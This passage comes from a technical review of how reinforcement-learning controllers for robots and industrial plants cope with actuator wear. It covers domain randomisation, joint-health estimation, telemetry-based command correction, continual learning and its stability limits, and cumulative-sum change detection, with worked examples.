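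For their powertrain bench, Yonezawa and colleagues also trained a policy by domain randomisation alone, and it had a similar drawback. On the nominal simulated plant, its average tracking error was 0.98, compared with 0.59 for a conventional controller designed for that plant. It also did worse on plants drawn at random from its own training range (0.95 compared with 0.65), and did better only when every parameter was at one end of its range (1.48 compared with 1.67). On the real bench, with a gap of 5 millimetres, the conventional controller again had the lower error, at 0.26 compared with 0.40.

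Yonezawa and colleagues suspect their randomisation ranges were too wide. But they didn't train a policy on the nominal plant alone, so some of the loss may come from the learning algorithm rather than the randomisation.

### Inferring the machine's condition from its motion

In the parts example, a controller that recognised the state of the gears could use the fast policy on new and worn gears and the gentle one on badly worn gears. It would average 81.7 parts an hour, compared with 70 for the best single policy, without reducing output on a healthy arm.

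A well-known method of this kind is *rapid motor adaptation*, published for legged robots in 2021. As Aljalbout and colleagues describe it, an encoder is trained to summarise the machine's dynamics from information available only in simulation. On the real robot, a second network estimates this summary from recent motion. The policy's weights stay fixed, but its commands change with the estimate.

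*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* tests whether giving the policy a separate health estimate for each joint helps. The simulator multiplies each joint's command by its health value, which is 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0 for a weakened joint. A network called HealthNet estimates these values from the last ten observations and commands, and the policy receives the estimates along with its usual measurements. The true values are used only to weaken the joints and to train HealthNet.

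The team compared this policy with one trained on healthy robots and with one trained on the same weakened joints but without health estimates. The second of these used the same learning algorithm, network size and amount of training as the team's policy. The table gives results on robots with weakened joints, averaged over three training runs.

| Simulated task | Trained on healthy joints | Trained on weakened joints | Weakened joints plus health estimates |
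|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, reward | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Go2 four-legged robot on flat ground, reward | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie two-legged robot on flat ground, reward | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Arm stacking cubes, success | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Arm opening a cabinet drawer, success | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

Training with weakened joints helped a little on most tasks, and the health estimates helped much more. Using a separate health value for each joint also helped. A version with a single overall value reached 82% of the full method's performance, and a version with no health input reached 75%.

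The comparison doesn't fully isolate the value of a health estimate, because HealthNet also gave the policy access to ten steps of history. A policy with the same history but no explicit health values might have closed part of the gap.

The results are also limited as evidence about wear. All the tests took place in simulation, and the mildest fault removed 30% of a joint's command, far more than a gearbox is likely to lose in a few months. Multiplying a command by 0.7 resembles a weak motor, but it doesn't make a joint stick or open a gap between gear teeth. On Go2 and Cassie, the health value reduced how far a joint was told to move. On a real robot, a joint with a weak motor would still be told to move the full distance and might fall short only under load.

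A real robot could run HealthNet on its ordinary measurements, without an extra sensor. But the network would have learned to recognize weakness in simulation, so someone would have to check it on real joints whose condition they knew. It also needs motion, and a joint at its operating point hardly moves.

### Correcting commands from motor telemetry

Many motors report their own temperature, current and supply voltage. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, use these readings to correct the commands of a frozen policy. Their adapter, TeAR, is a small neural network between the policy and the robot's low-level controller. It changes each component a of the command to γ·a + δ, limited to the range from −1 to 1, and computes γ and δ from the motor readings, the command and the robot's state. When all the readings are normal,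 TeAR fixes γ at 1 and δ at 0, so the command passes through unchanged.

To train the adapter, Sagar and Senanayake assumed that heat reduces a joint's capacity, the fraction of a command it carries out. Capacity is 100% up to 43 °C, then falls linearly to 5% at 75 °C. The training target is the original command divided by the capacity. At 59 °C the capacity is 0.525, so a command of 0.4 should become 0.76. A command of 0.8 would have to become 1.52, but the limit is 1, so the joint carries out only about two-thirds of the intended motion. Similar curves cover high current and low voltage. Sagar and Senanayake describe the curves as controlled test conditions and did not fit them to a particular robot.

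In simulation, the adapter raised average success under stress for all 18 combinations of policy and task. The team compared it with other methods on one of the frozen policies:

| Method | Average change in success under stress |
|---|---|
| TeAR | +18.3 points |
| Adaptive controller with extra feedback from the simulator | +15.5 points |
| Training with randomly disabled joints | +1.0 point |
| Domain randomisation | 0.0 points |
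| Method in the style of rapid motor adaptation | −4.3 points |

The zero for domain randomisation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the randomised policy's printed scores match those of an ordinarily fine-tuned policy to the last decimal in every column. This suggests that this retraining had little effect. The last row also seems to conflict with the success of HealthNet, which infers a joint's condition from motion too. The two studies used different tasks, training methods and models of degradation, so we can't tell which difference explains the different results.

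Part of TeAR's advantage came from knowing the curves. When the simulated joints followed different curves from the assumed ones, TeAR raised the success rate from 25.6% with the uncorrected policy to 31.8%, and the uncertainty range for that gain just included zero. Dividing each command by the assumed capacity gave 30.6%, and the difference between this and TeAR's result was well within the statistical uncertainty.

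Sagar and Senanayake then ran the adapter on a real, low-cost arm that had to lift an object. They heated the arm by working it under load. With a hot shoulder joint, the success rate rose from 75% to 85%, and with a hot shoulder and wrist it rose from 70% to 85%. There were 20 trials for each condition and method, so the gains were two and three extra successes, respectively.

The arm was hot but not worn, which matters because the telemetry measures heat and electrical load. A loose gear in a cool arm could leave all three readings normal, and TeAR would then correct nothing. Higher friction would be easier to detect because it makes the motor draw more current. But the adapter has learned to treat high current as a sign that the motor is near its limit, and friction may need a different correction.

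Wear causes such failures in practice. Sagar and Senanayake cite the developers of OpenVLA-OFT, a large robot-control model, who saw a two-armed robot's success rate drop sharply when they retested it some weeks later. The developers attributed the drop to wear in a few joints.

### Changes that the training range leaves out

A training range covers only the changes that engineers thought to include and that the simulator can represent. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) explains that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect on the motion as adding a torque at each joint, and that the simulator's equations restrict which torques those changes can produce.

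In the arm from the earlier sections, raising viscous friction from 0.25 to 0.5 newton-metre-seconds adds a torque of −0.25·v. If engineers randomise viscous friction over this range, the extra torque in training is always proportional to speed, and at 0.1 radians per second it is at most 0.025 newton-metres. If wear instead raises Coulomb friction by 0.3 newton-metres, the extra resistance at that speed is 12 times the largest the controller met in training, even though the training varied friction.

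Cha and colleagues replaced most of the usual randomisation with a broader kind. At the start of each episode, they gave a small neural network random weights and left it untrained. The network turned the robot's state into extra joint torques of up to 50 newton-metres. These torques were meant to produce many kinds of disturbance, including ones that changing the simulator's parameters would not create.

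They compared the method with ordinary domain randomisation and with *random force injection*, which adds random offsets and noise to the torques. In one test, a simulated humanoid had to walk at 0.8 metres per second while springs pulled its joints toward their starting positions. None of the training had included these springs. The table gives the average speeds in metres per second.

| Training method | Normal joints | Highest joint friction and damping in the range | Unfamiliar springs |
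|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Random force injection | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Random state-dependent torques | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Only the new method kept the robot walking at a useful speed with the springs, though it reached less than half the target speed. It was also faster on normal joints, so broader training doesn't always reduce performance on an unworn machine. The way engineers vary the simulation seems to matter, as well as the amount of variation.

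### The case for broad randomisation

Defenders of randomisation can reply that a policy can handle an effect missing from its training if some disturbance in training, whatever its cause, required roughly the same correction.

Tests on real hardware support the reply. Cha and colleagues moved their policies to TOCABI, a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms, whose gears have friction and hysteresis that common simulators represent poorly. Policies from all three training methods, including ordinary domain randomisation, walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor without further training. In a harder test on a soft gym mat, every policy trained with ordinary randomisation fell, while every policy trained with the new method crossed it.

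Some randomisation can be essential even when it brings no measured benefit in simulation. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation survived simulated runs about as often as the other policies. On the physical bicycle, policies trained this way vibrated strongly and fell immediately. This agrees with the 2020 perturbation tests, in which near-perfect policies failed after one parameter changed.

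Engineers have also begun to randomise effects that resemble wear. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), from ByteDance, trains a five-fingered robot hand with simulated backlash of varying width, partly to imitate worn gears. The simulator applies no torque when a finger is within a small distance of its target. This reproduces the lost motion of a loose gear but not the impact when the teeth meet again. The policy ran on a real hand without further training, and in ten trials it averaged 25 consecutive 90-degree turns of a cube before failing. The experiments don't include a policy trained without backlash, or a worn hand, so the effect of the simulated backlash is unknown.

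These results make it plausible that a broadly trained policy would tolerate moderate wear, especially wear that acts like an extra torque. They provide less evidence about sensor drift, because practice against random torques doesn't help a policy notice a wrong reading. The tests also didn't follow any one machine for months as its parts aged.

### Wear that the policy causes

These newer kinds of randomisation still sample each simulated machine without regard to how the policy used the last one. *Automatic domain randomisation* is a partial exception, since it widens each parameter's range once the policy performs well enough within the current one. The ranges depend on the policy's score, but not on how heavily the policy loads the gears.

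Training on independent draws can still prepare a policy for wear that has already happened. If a policy can handle a gearbox with doubled friction, it doesn't matter whether the friction came from rough use or age. But independent draws can lead training to pick a policy that wears out its own machine.

Suppose the engineers in the parts example simulate new gears in 45% of training episodes, worn gears in 45% and badly worn gears in 10%. The fast policy then averages 83 parts an hour in training and the moderate policy 80.5, so training selects the fast one. On the real arm, the fast policy's hard accelerations might leave the gears badly worn for half of each service interval, new for a quarter and worn for a quarter. Its average would then fall to 46 parts an hour. The moderate policy would still average 80.5 if its gears followed the training split.

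Worst-case training is less prone to this error because its guarantee holds for every condition in the set, regardless of how the machine got there. The gentle policy places at least 60 parts an hour in all three conditions. But the guarantee doesn't cover conditions outside the set, and a policy trained this way can still wear a machine into one of them.

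## Can a controller keep learning after deployment and remain stable?

A policy trained on many simulated machines has fixed weights after deployment, so it cannot adjust to wear that takes the machine outside the range covered in training. If the weights kept changing while the policy ran the machine, it could adapt to wear that nobody foresaw. But this adds a second feedback loop, in which the weights determine the commands, the commands determine the data, and the data change the weights. That loop can be unstable even when every fixed setting of the weights would keep the machine stable.

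### The case against freezing a policy

Behdin and colleagues argue that a policy should never stop learning in what they call *measurable deployment*, where the network cannot represent the best policy or finding it would take too much data or computation, but a trustworthy reward signal is still available after installation. They borrow a definition from Abel and colleagues (2023), under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never stop learning. Checkers does not meet this definition because a program has already solved the game, but a wearing robot arm does because its best policy keeps changing. The arm's joint sensor and motor current can supply a reward at every step.

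They list four ways in which the world changes after deployment:

- The controller's own actions change what it meets later, as when hard driving loosens a gearbox.
- The environment changes for outside reasons, such as the seasons or ageing hardware.
- The goals change, for example when a building's owner tightens a temperature limit.
- Situations arise that were absent from training, including rare events with very bad outcomes.

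Two examples of successful continual learning are online services. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, updates its model from users' responses every 1.5 to 2 hours. One update reduced the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. The ride-hailing company Lyft gained more than $30 million a year from a matching program that learns as it runs. These examples show that continual learning can work at scale, but a poor torque command can break a gearbox, which is much more serious than briefly distracting a programmer with a poor code suggestion.

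### The Rusting Pendulum

For wear, Behdin and colleagues offer a simulation in which a motor has to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there. At each step, the rod's speed changes by

(gravity + motor torque − b·speed)·Δt

where b is the friction in the joint. It grows roughly with the square of time, with some random variation. The policy receives the rod's position and speed but not b.

The learner, Sarsa(λ), estimates the future reward of each of seven torque levels and updates the estimates at a constant rate of 0.1. It ran for 250,000 steps without a reset. Every 30,000 steps, the team saved a copy of the policy and ran it with no further learning. They repeated the experiment 30 times.

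The later frozen copies did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum but got worse on the rusting one, because a policy trained at low friction had not learned the larger torques needed to recover at high friction. The learner stayed close to the best achievable performance there. The paper presents these results as curves without summary scores, and notes that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

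The experiment supports continual learning when friction changes a lot between one saved copy of the policy and the next. If a joint stiffened by 1% a month, a frozen copy would keep working far longer. The experiment does not show that wear destabilises an operating point. Extra friction makes balancing easier because an upright rod tips more slowly, and the old policies failed because they could not swing the rod back up. The rust also depends on elapsed time rather than on the commands, so the learner could not damage its own joint.

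### Discounting old data

A learner that keeps all its data adapts slowly to a worn machine, and its estimated uncertainty can be small even when its model is wrong. Suppose the balancing plant from the earlier sections runs for 100 episodes of 100 steps, with a test signal whose variance is a tenth of the noise variance. The actuator's effectiveness is 1 for the first 90 episodes and 0.5 for the last ten. A model fitted to all the data estimates the effectiveness at about 0.95, with a standard error of 0.03, which puts the current true value about 14 standard errors away. Fitting only the last ten episodes gives an estimate of about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.1.

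*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways to discard old data. One deletes all stored data every H episodes, and the other keeps only the latest w episodes. The controller fits a model to the remaining data and plans with it, adding a bonus for commands whose effects are uncertain.

Their guarantee concerns *dynamic regret*, the reward lost in comparison with the best policy for each episode's plant, added up over N episodes. If p is the reset period or window length, regret grows no faster than

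N·√(γ³/p) + γ·p^(3/2)·P

apart from logarithmic factors and the length of an episode. P is the total change in the dynamics, and γ measures how hard they are to learn from p episodes. A longer window reduces the first term, because the model has more data, and increases the second, because more of that data is out of date. If P grows slowly enough, for example like the logarithm of N, a suitable window makes the average loss per episode shrink towards zero.

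Steady wear is less favourable. If it changes the plant by v in every episode, P is about v·N and the average loss need not vanish. If we treat γ as constant, the best window is proportional to 1/√v and the bound on the average loss is proportional to the fourth root of v. If wear were 16 times slower, the best window would be four times as long, but the bound would only halve.

Low regret does not guarantee stability either. The theory assumes the reward at each step is bounded, so an episode in which the machine goes out of control adds only a limited amount to the total regret, however much the repair costs.

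The team tested both methods on a simulated pendulum, a running robot and a hopping robot whose motors lost strength over time. Regret grew more slowly with either method than with a learner that kept all its data. They also tested the reset method on a real radio-controlled car that had to slide into a parking place, gradually lowering its maximum throttle from the 14th episode. After 30 episodes, the car could still park with the reset method but not with the learner that kept all its data. This is useful evidence from hardware, but the throttle loss followed a set schedule, and both versions kept learning, so the test does not compare learning with a frozen policy.

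Old information also survives in a policy's estimates of future reward. Many algorithms store a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and update it only from recorded experience. When the machine stops visiting a state, its value can remain as it was when the machine was new. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, add a second update. The program picks states at random from the whole range of possible states, visited or not, and moves their values towards a baseline Q₀:

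Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)·Q(s, a) + η·Q₀

With η = 0.01, if an unvisited state receives this update at every step, its value keeps 37% of its original distance from the baseline after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. The paper proves that this value converges to the baseline. It also derives an error bound that is smallest with either complete forgetting or none, depending on whether the baseline or the old value is closer to the truth. Usually nobody knows which is closer, so an intermediate η is a compromise.

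In each of six simulated tasks with drifting dynamics or rewards, the method improved every algorithm it was added to. It had the best average rank among the methods compared, but the difference was not statistically significant. PPO, which trains only on recent experience, was close behind. There were no hardware tests.

A baseline that encourages exploration can be risky for a machine that should stay near its operating point. In one task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill while its engine loses power. Rewards in this task are negative, so a baseline of zero makes unfamiliar states seem better than familiar ones. The car explored around its usual path and found longer routes to the top. The same baseline could encourage a balancing arm to try angles from which it cannot recover.

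### How adaptation can destabilise a sound plant

Learning can make a control loop unstable even when nothing has worn. The classic demonstration is *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985). The stability proofs for adaptive controllers of the time assumed that the engineer's model included all of the plant's dynamics.

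In one example, the model is dy/dt = −y + 2u, where u is the command and y the output. The real plant also has a fast stage that delays the effect of a command by about 0.13 seconds. The controller applies u = k₁·r − k₂·y, where r is the target, and a program adjusts both gains to make the output follow a desired response. The ideal gains are k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = 1. In the model, the loop is stable for any positive k₂, but on the real plant it becomes unstable once k₂ exceeds about 17.

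The program raises k₂ at a rate proportional to the tracking error multiplied by the output. If the target is constant and a small ripple disturbs the measured output, the ripple appears in both the error and the output. Their product then contains the ripple's square, which is never negative, so k₂ keeps rising. The program also raises k₁, which keeps the average output on target. With a ripple amplitude of 0.1 and an adaptation rate of 1, the average square is 0.005. The two gains share this drift equally, so each rises by 0.0025 per second, and k₂ takes about 107 minutes to go from 1 to 17. As with bursting, the output looks normal for most of that time, and then the fast stage begins to oscillate.

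A rapidly varying target can cause the same failure. When the target oscillates at about 16 radians per second, the real plant's response lags it by half a cycle, so the program adjusts the gains in the wrong direction. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not rely on the existing algorithms where instability was unacceptable.

Flexible gears, sensor filters and communication delays can all act as the fast stage in a robot. Wear can lower the largest safe gain, because a looser gearbox responds later. In this example, slower adaptation would slow the drift but not stop it. At a tenth of the rate, k₂ would take nearly 18 hours to reach 17 instead of just under two. Stopping the drift requires a different change, such as limiting the gain or pausing adaptation when the error is small.

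### Keeping learning slower than the plant

Slow learning does help with a different problem, in which the weights change again before the plant has responded to their previous change. Engineers avoid this by *time-scale separation*, which means keeping learning much slower than the plant's motion. Lippi gives a condition for a neural network that adds corrections to a conventional controller.

The conventional controller must first make the plant settle into a predictable motion for any fixed weights θ. The loss then depends only on the weights. Let L be the largest rate at which the loss's slope changes with respect to the weights. Gradient descent, which moves the weights downhill by the learning rate times the slope, reduces the loss at every update if the learning rate is below 2/L.

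For a single weight with a quadratic loss, each update multiplies the error in the weight by 1 − rate·L, where L is the curvature of the loss. If L = 4, the error shrinks only when the learning rate is below 0.5. A rate of 0.1 leaves 60% of the error after each update. A rate of 0.4 also leaves 60%, but with the opposite sign. At 0.6, the factor is −1.4 and the error grows.

This bound assumes that the plant has settled before each update. If the learner updates at every step, the true limit can be lower. Take the balancing plant with its frozen feedback and one learned weight θ, which the learner adds to the command to cancel a constant push d:

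x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + θ(k) + d

For a fixed θ, the plant settles at x = 10·(θ + d). The loss ½x² then has L = 100, so the bound on the learning rate is 0.02. If the learner instead updates at every step using the current x, with θ(k+1) = θ(k) − rate·10·x(k), the combined loop is stable only for rates below 0.01.

Wear lowers this limit further. When the actuator has lost half its original effectiveness, the plant follows x(k+1) = 0.975·x(k) + 0.5·θ(k) + d. If the learner still uses the factor of 10 from the new machine, the limit falls to 0.005. A learning rate of 0.007 is safe on the new machine but unstable on the worn one, where oscillations double in amplitude about every 139 steps. The worn machine would be stable if θ were frozen.

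The remedy is to choose a much lower learning rate, which is usually still fast enough to track gradual wear. If the best weight moves by v per step and the learner removes a fraction q of its error per step, the weight trails the best value by about v/q. Suppose fouling in a cooling plant moves the best weight by 30% over six months, or about 52,000 five-minute steps. A learner that removes a thousandth of its error per step would trail by only about 0.6%. Repairs are harder to track because they change the best weight suddenly, and the same learner would need about ten days to remove 95% of the resulting error.

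Nobody can calculate L exactly for a large network on a running machine. Lippi suggests limiting how sharply the network can respond before it is installed, then estimating the curvature during operation with calculations that need less computing power. The choice of training algorithm also matters. Behdin and colleagues cite a finding that Adam and RMSProp, two widely used optimisers, adapted their step sizes poorly in a simple continual-learning problem. Both divide each update by the recent size of the slopes, so they can take large steps near an operating point, where the slopes are small.

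### A frozen network and a learning one

Lippi compared frozen and learning networks on a simulated joint with one degree of freedom:

x(k+1) = 1.05·x(k) + 0.15·x(k)³ + u(k) + noise

The cubic term pushes the joint away from zero and grows quickly with the angle. A conventional controller first made the joint follow a sine wave of amplitude 0.3 radians for 150 steps, and a network with eight hidden units learned from the data. At 0.3 radians the cubic term is 0.004, well below the noise's standard deviation of 0.025, so the data contained almost no trace of it. The joint then had to follow a much larger wave, with the network's output added to the conventional controller's.

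With a frozen network, 64 of 100 runs diverged. The table gives mean squared tracking errors. All rows except the last are averages over the 36 runs in which the frozen network did not diverge.

| Controller | Tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.2037 |
| With frozen network | 0.1218 |
| With bounded online learning | 0.0044 |
| With too low a learning rate | 0.7096 |
| With too high a learning rate and no limit on the slope | 19.3 |
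| Classical adaptive controller, tested separately | 0.0062 |

Bounded learning cut the error to 1/28 of the frozen network's. The bound limited the size of the slope used in each update to 0.5. The second-to-last row both uses a high learning rate and removes this limit, so it doesn't show which change caused the failure. An error of 19.3 corresponds to about 4.4 radians in a joint whose simulated stops are at 5, so the joint was out of control.

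Learning too slowly was also worse than not using a network. The variance of that result was about 14, which suggests that one or two runs went badly wrong while the rest were acceptable.

The comparison is strong evidence against freezing this network but provides little evidence about wear, because the plant's equation never changed. The amplitude of the task changed at deployment, which took the joint into states missing from the training data. Training on larger movements might have prevented much of the failure. A frozen model identified with a method designed to remove the bias from collecting data under feedback still failed, with an error of 0.2122.

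The results also omit how the learning network did in the 64 runs where the frozen one diverged. The classical adaptive controller, whose theory includes a stability guarantee, achieved almost the same accuracy as the learning network, so most of the benefit in this example came from adapting rather than from using a neural network. A robot with several joints would be harder, because a learned correction at one joint also moves the others.

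### When the controller and its data settle together

Even with a low learning rate, the weights and the machine's motion might never settle, because each change of weights alters the data for the next. In November 2026, Galatolo and Lippi worked out conditions under which both do. They describe the noisy plant by the probability distribution μ of its states. At each step,

μ(n+1) = P_θ(n)·μ(n)

θ(n+1) = θ(n) − δ·G(μ(n), θ(n))

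The operator P_θ moves the distribution forward one step under a controller with weights θ, δ is the learning rate, and G is the slope of the loss averaged over the current distribution. The distribution and weights are at an *adaptive equilibrium* if P_θ leaves the distribution unchanged and the average slope is zero. Learning from the data the controller produces then leaves the weights unchanged, much as retraining leaves a performatively stable policy unchanged.

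Galatolo and Lippi prove that a nearby starting point converges to such an equilibrium at an exponential rate under these conditions:

- The distribution and the average slope respond smoothly to small changes in the weights.
- With the weights fixed, any disturbance to the distribution dies out exponentially.
- Every eigenvalue of a certain matrix J has a positive real part.
- The learning rate is small enough.

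The matrix J describes how the average slope responds to a change in the weights, and it has two parts. The first is the response on a fixed set of data. The second, which ordinary training ignores, is the additional response because new weights change the distribution of states. In one simulation, where the learned correction could not represent the cubic term, the first part was 0.150 for one weight and the second added 0.215, so the weight settled more than twice as fast as a calculation with fixed data would predict. In another plant, the second part could be negative and large enough to prevent convergence.

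The team also raised the learning rate until learning failed. The plant had the same cubic term and a noise level of 0.05, and the theoretical limit on the learning rate was very close to 2. At 1.85, the weights alternated around their final values and settled. Between 2.00 and about 2.19, the weights kept alternating but the state stayed near zero, so someone watching only the machine's position could easily have missed that the learning was already unstable. Above 2.19, the learned correction weakened the conventional controller so much that the state spread across its whole permitted range.

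Another simulation started with a learned correction, a polynomial with four adjustable coefficients, that had been trained with a stronger conventional controller than the one used at deployment. With the coefficients frozen, the state moved away from zero and clustered near +1.4 and −1.4. When learning resumed, the state returned to a single cluster around zero. Noise was higher at deployment than in training, which gave the learner more varied data to use in recovering.

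Learning can be very slow when noise is low. With a learning rate of 0.10, the slowest combination of weights took about 2,300 steps to settle when the noise level was 0.18 and about 78,000 when it was 0.10. At that lower noise level, 78,000 steps take 13 minutes for an arm controlled a hundred times a second, but about nine months for a cooling plant with five-minute steps. Over those months, the plant's equipment would foul and perhaps be cleaned.

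The theorem covers a plant whose equation stays fixed. Wear moves the equilibrium, and the proof does not establish whether the learner can track it. The proof also uses averages over the whole distribution of states, whereas a real learner receives one state at a time, which introduces sampling noise. Galatolo and Lippi leave this noise, stored past data and changing targets to future work.

### Forgetting, stiff networks and risky experiments

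A controller that adapts to a worn machine may lose its ability to control an unworn one. Lippi notes that updating from one measurement at a time makes a network fit its current motion and forget the rest of the state space. This did no harm in a task that repeated the same wave, but it could after a repair. The methods that discard old data forget by design. Engineers could reduce the damage by keeping earlier versions of the policy, since a version from before the wear may suit the repaired machine better than the current one.

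Deep networks that train for a long time on changing data can also lose the ability to learn, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. The Rusting Pendulum experiment could not test for this in a deep network because its learner combined fixed features linearly. One remedy is to partly reset the network. In simulations with neural networks, Iten and colleagues regularly moved the weights of both the model and the policy a fifth of the way towards new random values.

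On a live machine, such a reset can itself be dangerous. Suppose the random values average to zero, so the reset cuts the policy's gain in the balancing plant from 0.15 to 0.12. A new machine would still be stable, with a closed-loop factor of 0.93. With the actuator at 40% of its original effectiveness, however, the reset would raise the factor from 0.99 to 1.002, and the machine would slowly tip over. It would be safer to reset a copy of the policy and retrain it before it takes control. In simulation, Störck and colleagues' method earned more reward than periodic resets on all six tasks, so resets may not always be necessary.

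Exploration is risky for a similar reason. A learner has to try commands other than those it currently rates best, and the uncertainty bonus of Iten and colleagues directs it towards situations that its model predicts poorly. This is acceptable for a small car on a test track, but may not be for a humanoid robot or a hospital's cooling plant.

The reward signal can be wrong too. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a degrading sensor may corrupt it, and they restrict their argument to trustworthy rewards. If the arm's angle sensor drifts, continual learning would only make the arm better at holding the wrong angle.

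### Does the tested controller still exist?

For an engineer who has to approve a machine, the most important objection to a learning controller is that it does not remain the controller that passed the tests. Engineers can run a frozen policy through thousands of cases and catalogue its failures before it controls anything. Behdin and colleagues reply that freezing a policy is not enough to make it safe, because the machine still changes. Performance then either declines or depends on people to notice and intervene.

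They are right about the closed loop, since tests on a new arm are weak evidence of how the same policy will behave on a badly worn one. But with frozen weights, only the plant changes, usually slowly, and engineers can test the policy in advance on simulated machines at several stages of wear. With continual learning, the policy changes too, and one bad batch of data can alter it within minutes. None of the experiments above shows that a learning neural controller stays stable for months on hardware that wears through use.

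Part of the disagreement is over who decides when to update. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as continual learning if the system itself triggers it, but object to schedules that depend on human judgement. They also recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves. BCOOLER, the controller tested on two cooling plants, came close to combining these aims. Its networks retrained every day, and its engineers had a test of whether a model responded correctly to its commands. When fouling builds up over months, a day's delay does little harm and leaves time to reject a bad update. A robot that loses a gear tooth mid-task cannot wait a day. The safer choice for that robot is probably a small, strictly limited learned correction added to a conventional controller that can keep the damaged robot stable without it.

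## How can an operator tell that the plant has changed?

Operators have to notice when the machine changes, whether engineers retrain the policy every day or leave it frozen for a year. A fall in reward or task success is the obvious sign, but it usually comes late because feedback compensates for wear until the actuator reaches its limit.

Monitoring a motor's current can give an operator months of warning that the motor is wearing out. Suppose the level arm's motor delivers 1 newton-metre per ampere when new and can draw at most 7 amperes. Holding the arm level takes 4.9 amperes at first, 5.4 after the torque per ampere has fallen by 10%, and 6.1 after it has fallen by 20%. If the controller has integral action, the arm still returns exactly to level, so a reward for staying level doesn't change. After a 30% fall, the current reaches its limit, and any further loss of torque lets the arm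 drop.

### Adding up small prediction errors

Engineers can also compare the machine with a model of how it behaved when new. At each step the model predicts the next measurement, and the prediction error is the measured value minus the predicted one. A single error is mostly noise, but wear can push many errors in the same direction.

The *cumulative sum* test adds them up. Let z(k) be the prediction error at step k, divided by its usual standard deviation. The test computes

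S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − κ)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance κ makes S fall back to zero while the errors average zero. Engineers often set it to half the shift they want to detect. In this invented series κ is 0.5, and the machine changes after step 5 so that the errors average about 1.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
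| z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

With a threshold of 4, the alarm comes at step 12, the seventh step after the change. No single error reaches two standard deviations, so a rule based on individual errors of that size would not have raised an alarm. A threshold of 2 would have raised the alarm at step 8, but it would raise many more false alarms. The next table gives approximate averages for independent, normally distributed errors.

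| Threshold h | Steps between false alarms | Steps to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Steps to detect a shift of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 18 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 77 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 | 740 |
| 20 | 3 billion | 40 | 320,000 |

An arm controlled a hundred times a second can use a threshold of 20, which would give about one false alarm a year and detect the larger shift in 0.4 seconds and the smaller one in under an hour. On a cooling plant with five-minute steps, the same threshold would take three years to detect the smaller shift. A threshold of 8 would detect it in two and a half days but give a false alarm about every two months. A smaller allowance detects small shifts sooner but also causes more false alarms.

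Real errors are rarely independent. A hot afternoon can push a cooling model's errors in one direction for hours, so the sum rises without any wear. Kim, Park and colleagues point out that a pick-and-place arm's repeated cycle of speeding up, moving steadily, slowing and stopping can also undermine simple anomaly detectors. *Physical AI* recommends judging each measurement against the current phase of the task. For example, resistance is normal while a robot tightens a cap but may indicate a fault before the threads engage.

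The reference model has to stay fixed. If engineers retrain it every day, it adapts to the wear and its errors stay small even as the plant changes. *Physical AI* similarly warns that retraining after every deviation may teach a policy to compensate for a deteriorating machine.

The average error can also stay at zero when an actuator weakens. In the balancing plant from the earlier sections, the new machine's model predicts 1.05·x + u. When the actuator has lost half its effectiveness, the error is −0.5·u plus noise. The command u is positive about as often as negative, so the error still averages zero. Summing the error times the command reveals the weakness, because that product averages zero on a new machine and less than zero on the weakened one.

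Even this fails in the earlier example where higher friction exactly offsets the weaker actuator and the closed-loop factor stays at 0.90.

### Changes that leave no trace in the log

*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) calls a change in the plant *dormant* if the deployed policy produces the same distribution of trajectories before and after it. The simplest case is a robot whose current task never uses one of its joints. That joint's motor can lose most of its strength without affecting any measurement, and the loss matters only when the robot gets a new task that uses the joint. No statistical test on logs from normal operation can find a dormant change, however much data there is. To detect one, the operator has to command a motion that uses the affected part.

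Their method assumes that at most one actuator has changed. It has a library of short test motions, each designed to exercise a particular actuator, and a model predicts the response to each motion from a healthy machine and from one with a known fault. After a test, the program computes the score

S = ⟨r, h⟩ / ‖h‖

where r is the measured response minus the healthy prediction, and h is the faulty prediction minus the healthy one. The score is large when the machine departs from normal in the direction that the fault would cause. The program sorts scores into a few categories, updates the probability that each actuator is the faulty one, and picks the next test for the most useful information per unit of cost.

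The size of the response also indicates how severe the fault is. Suppose a test command moves a healthy joint by 10 degrees and a joint at 35% effectiveness by 3.5 degrees. A joint that moves 7 degrees is then at about 70% effectiveness. The program uses this estimate only if the category the score falls in is more likely with a fault than without one, so that noise on a healthy joint isn't mistaken for damage.

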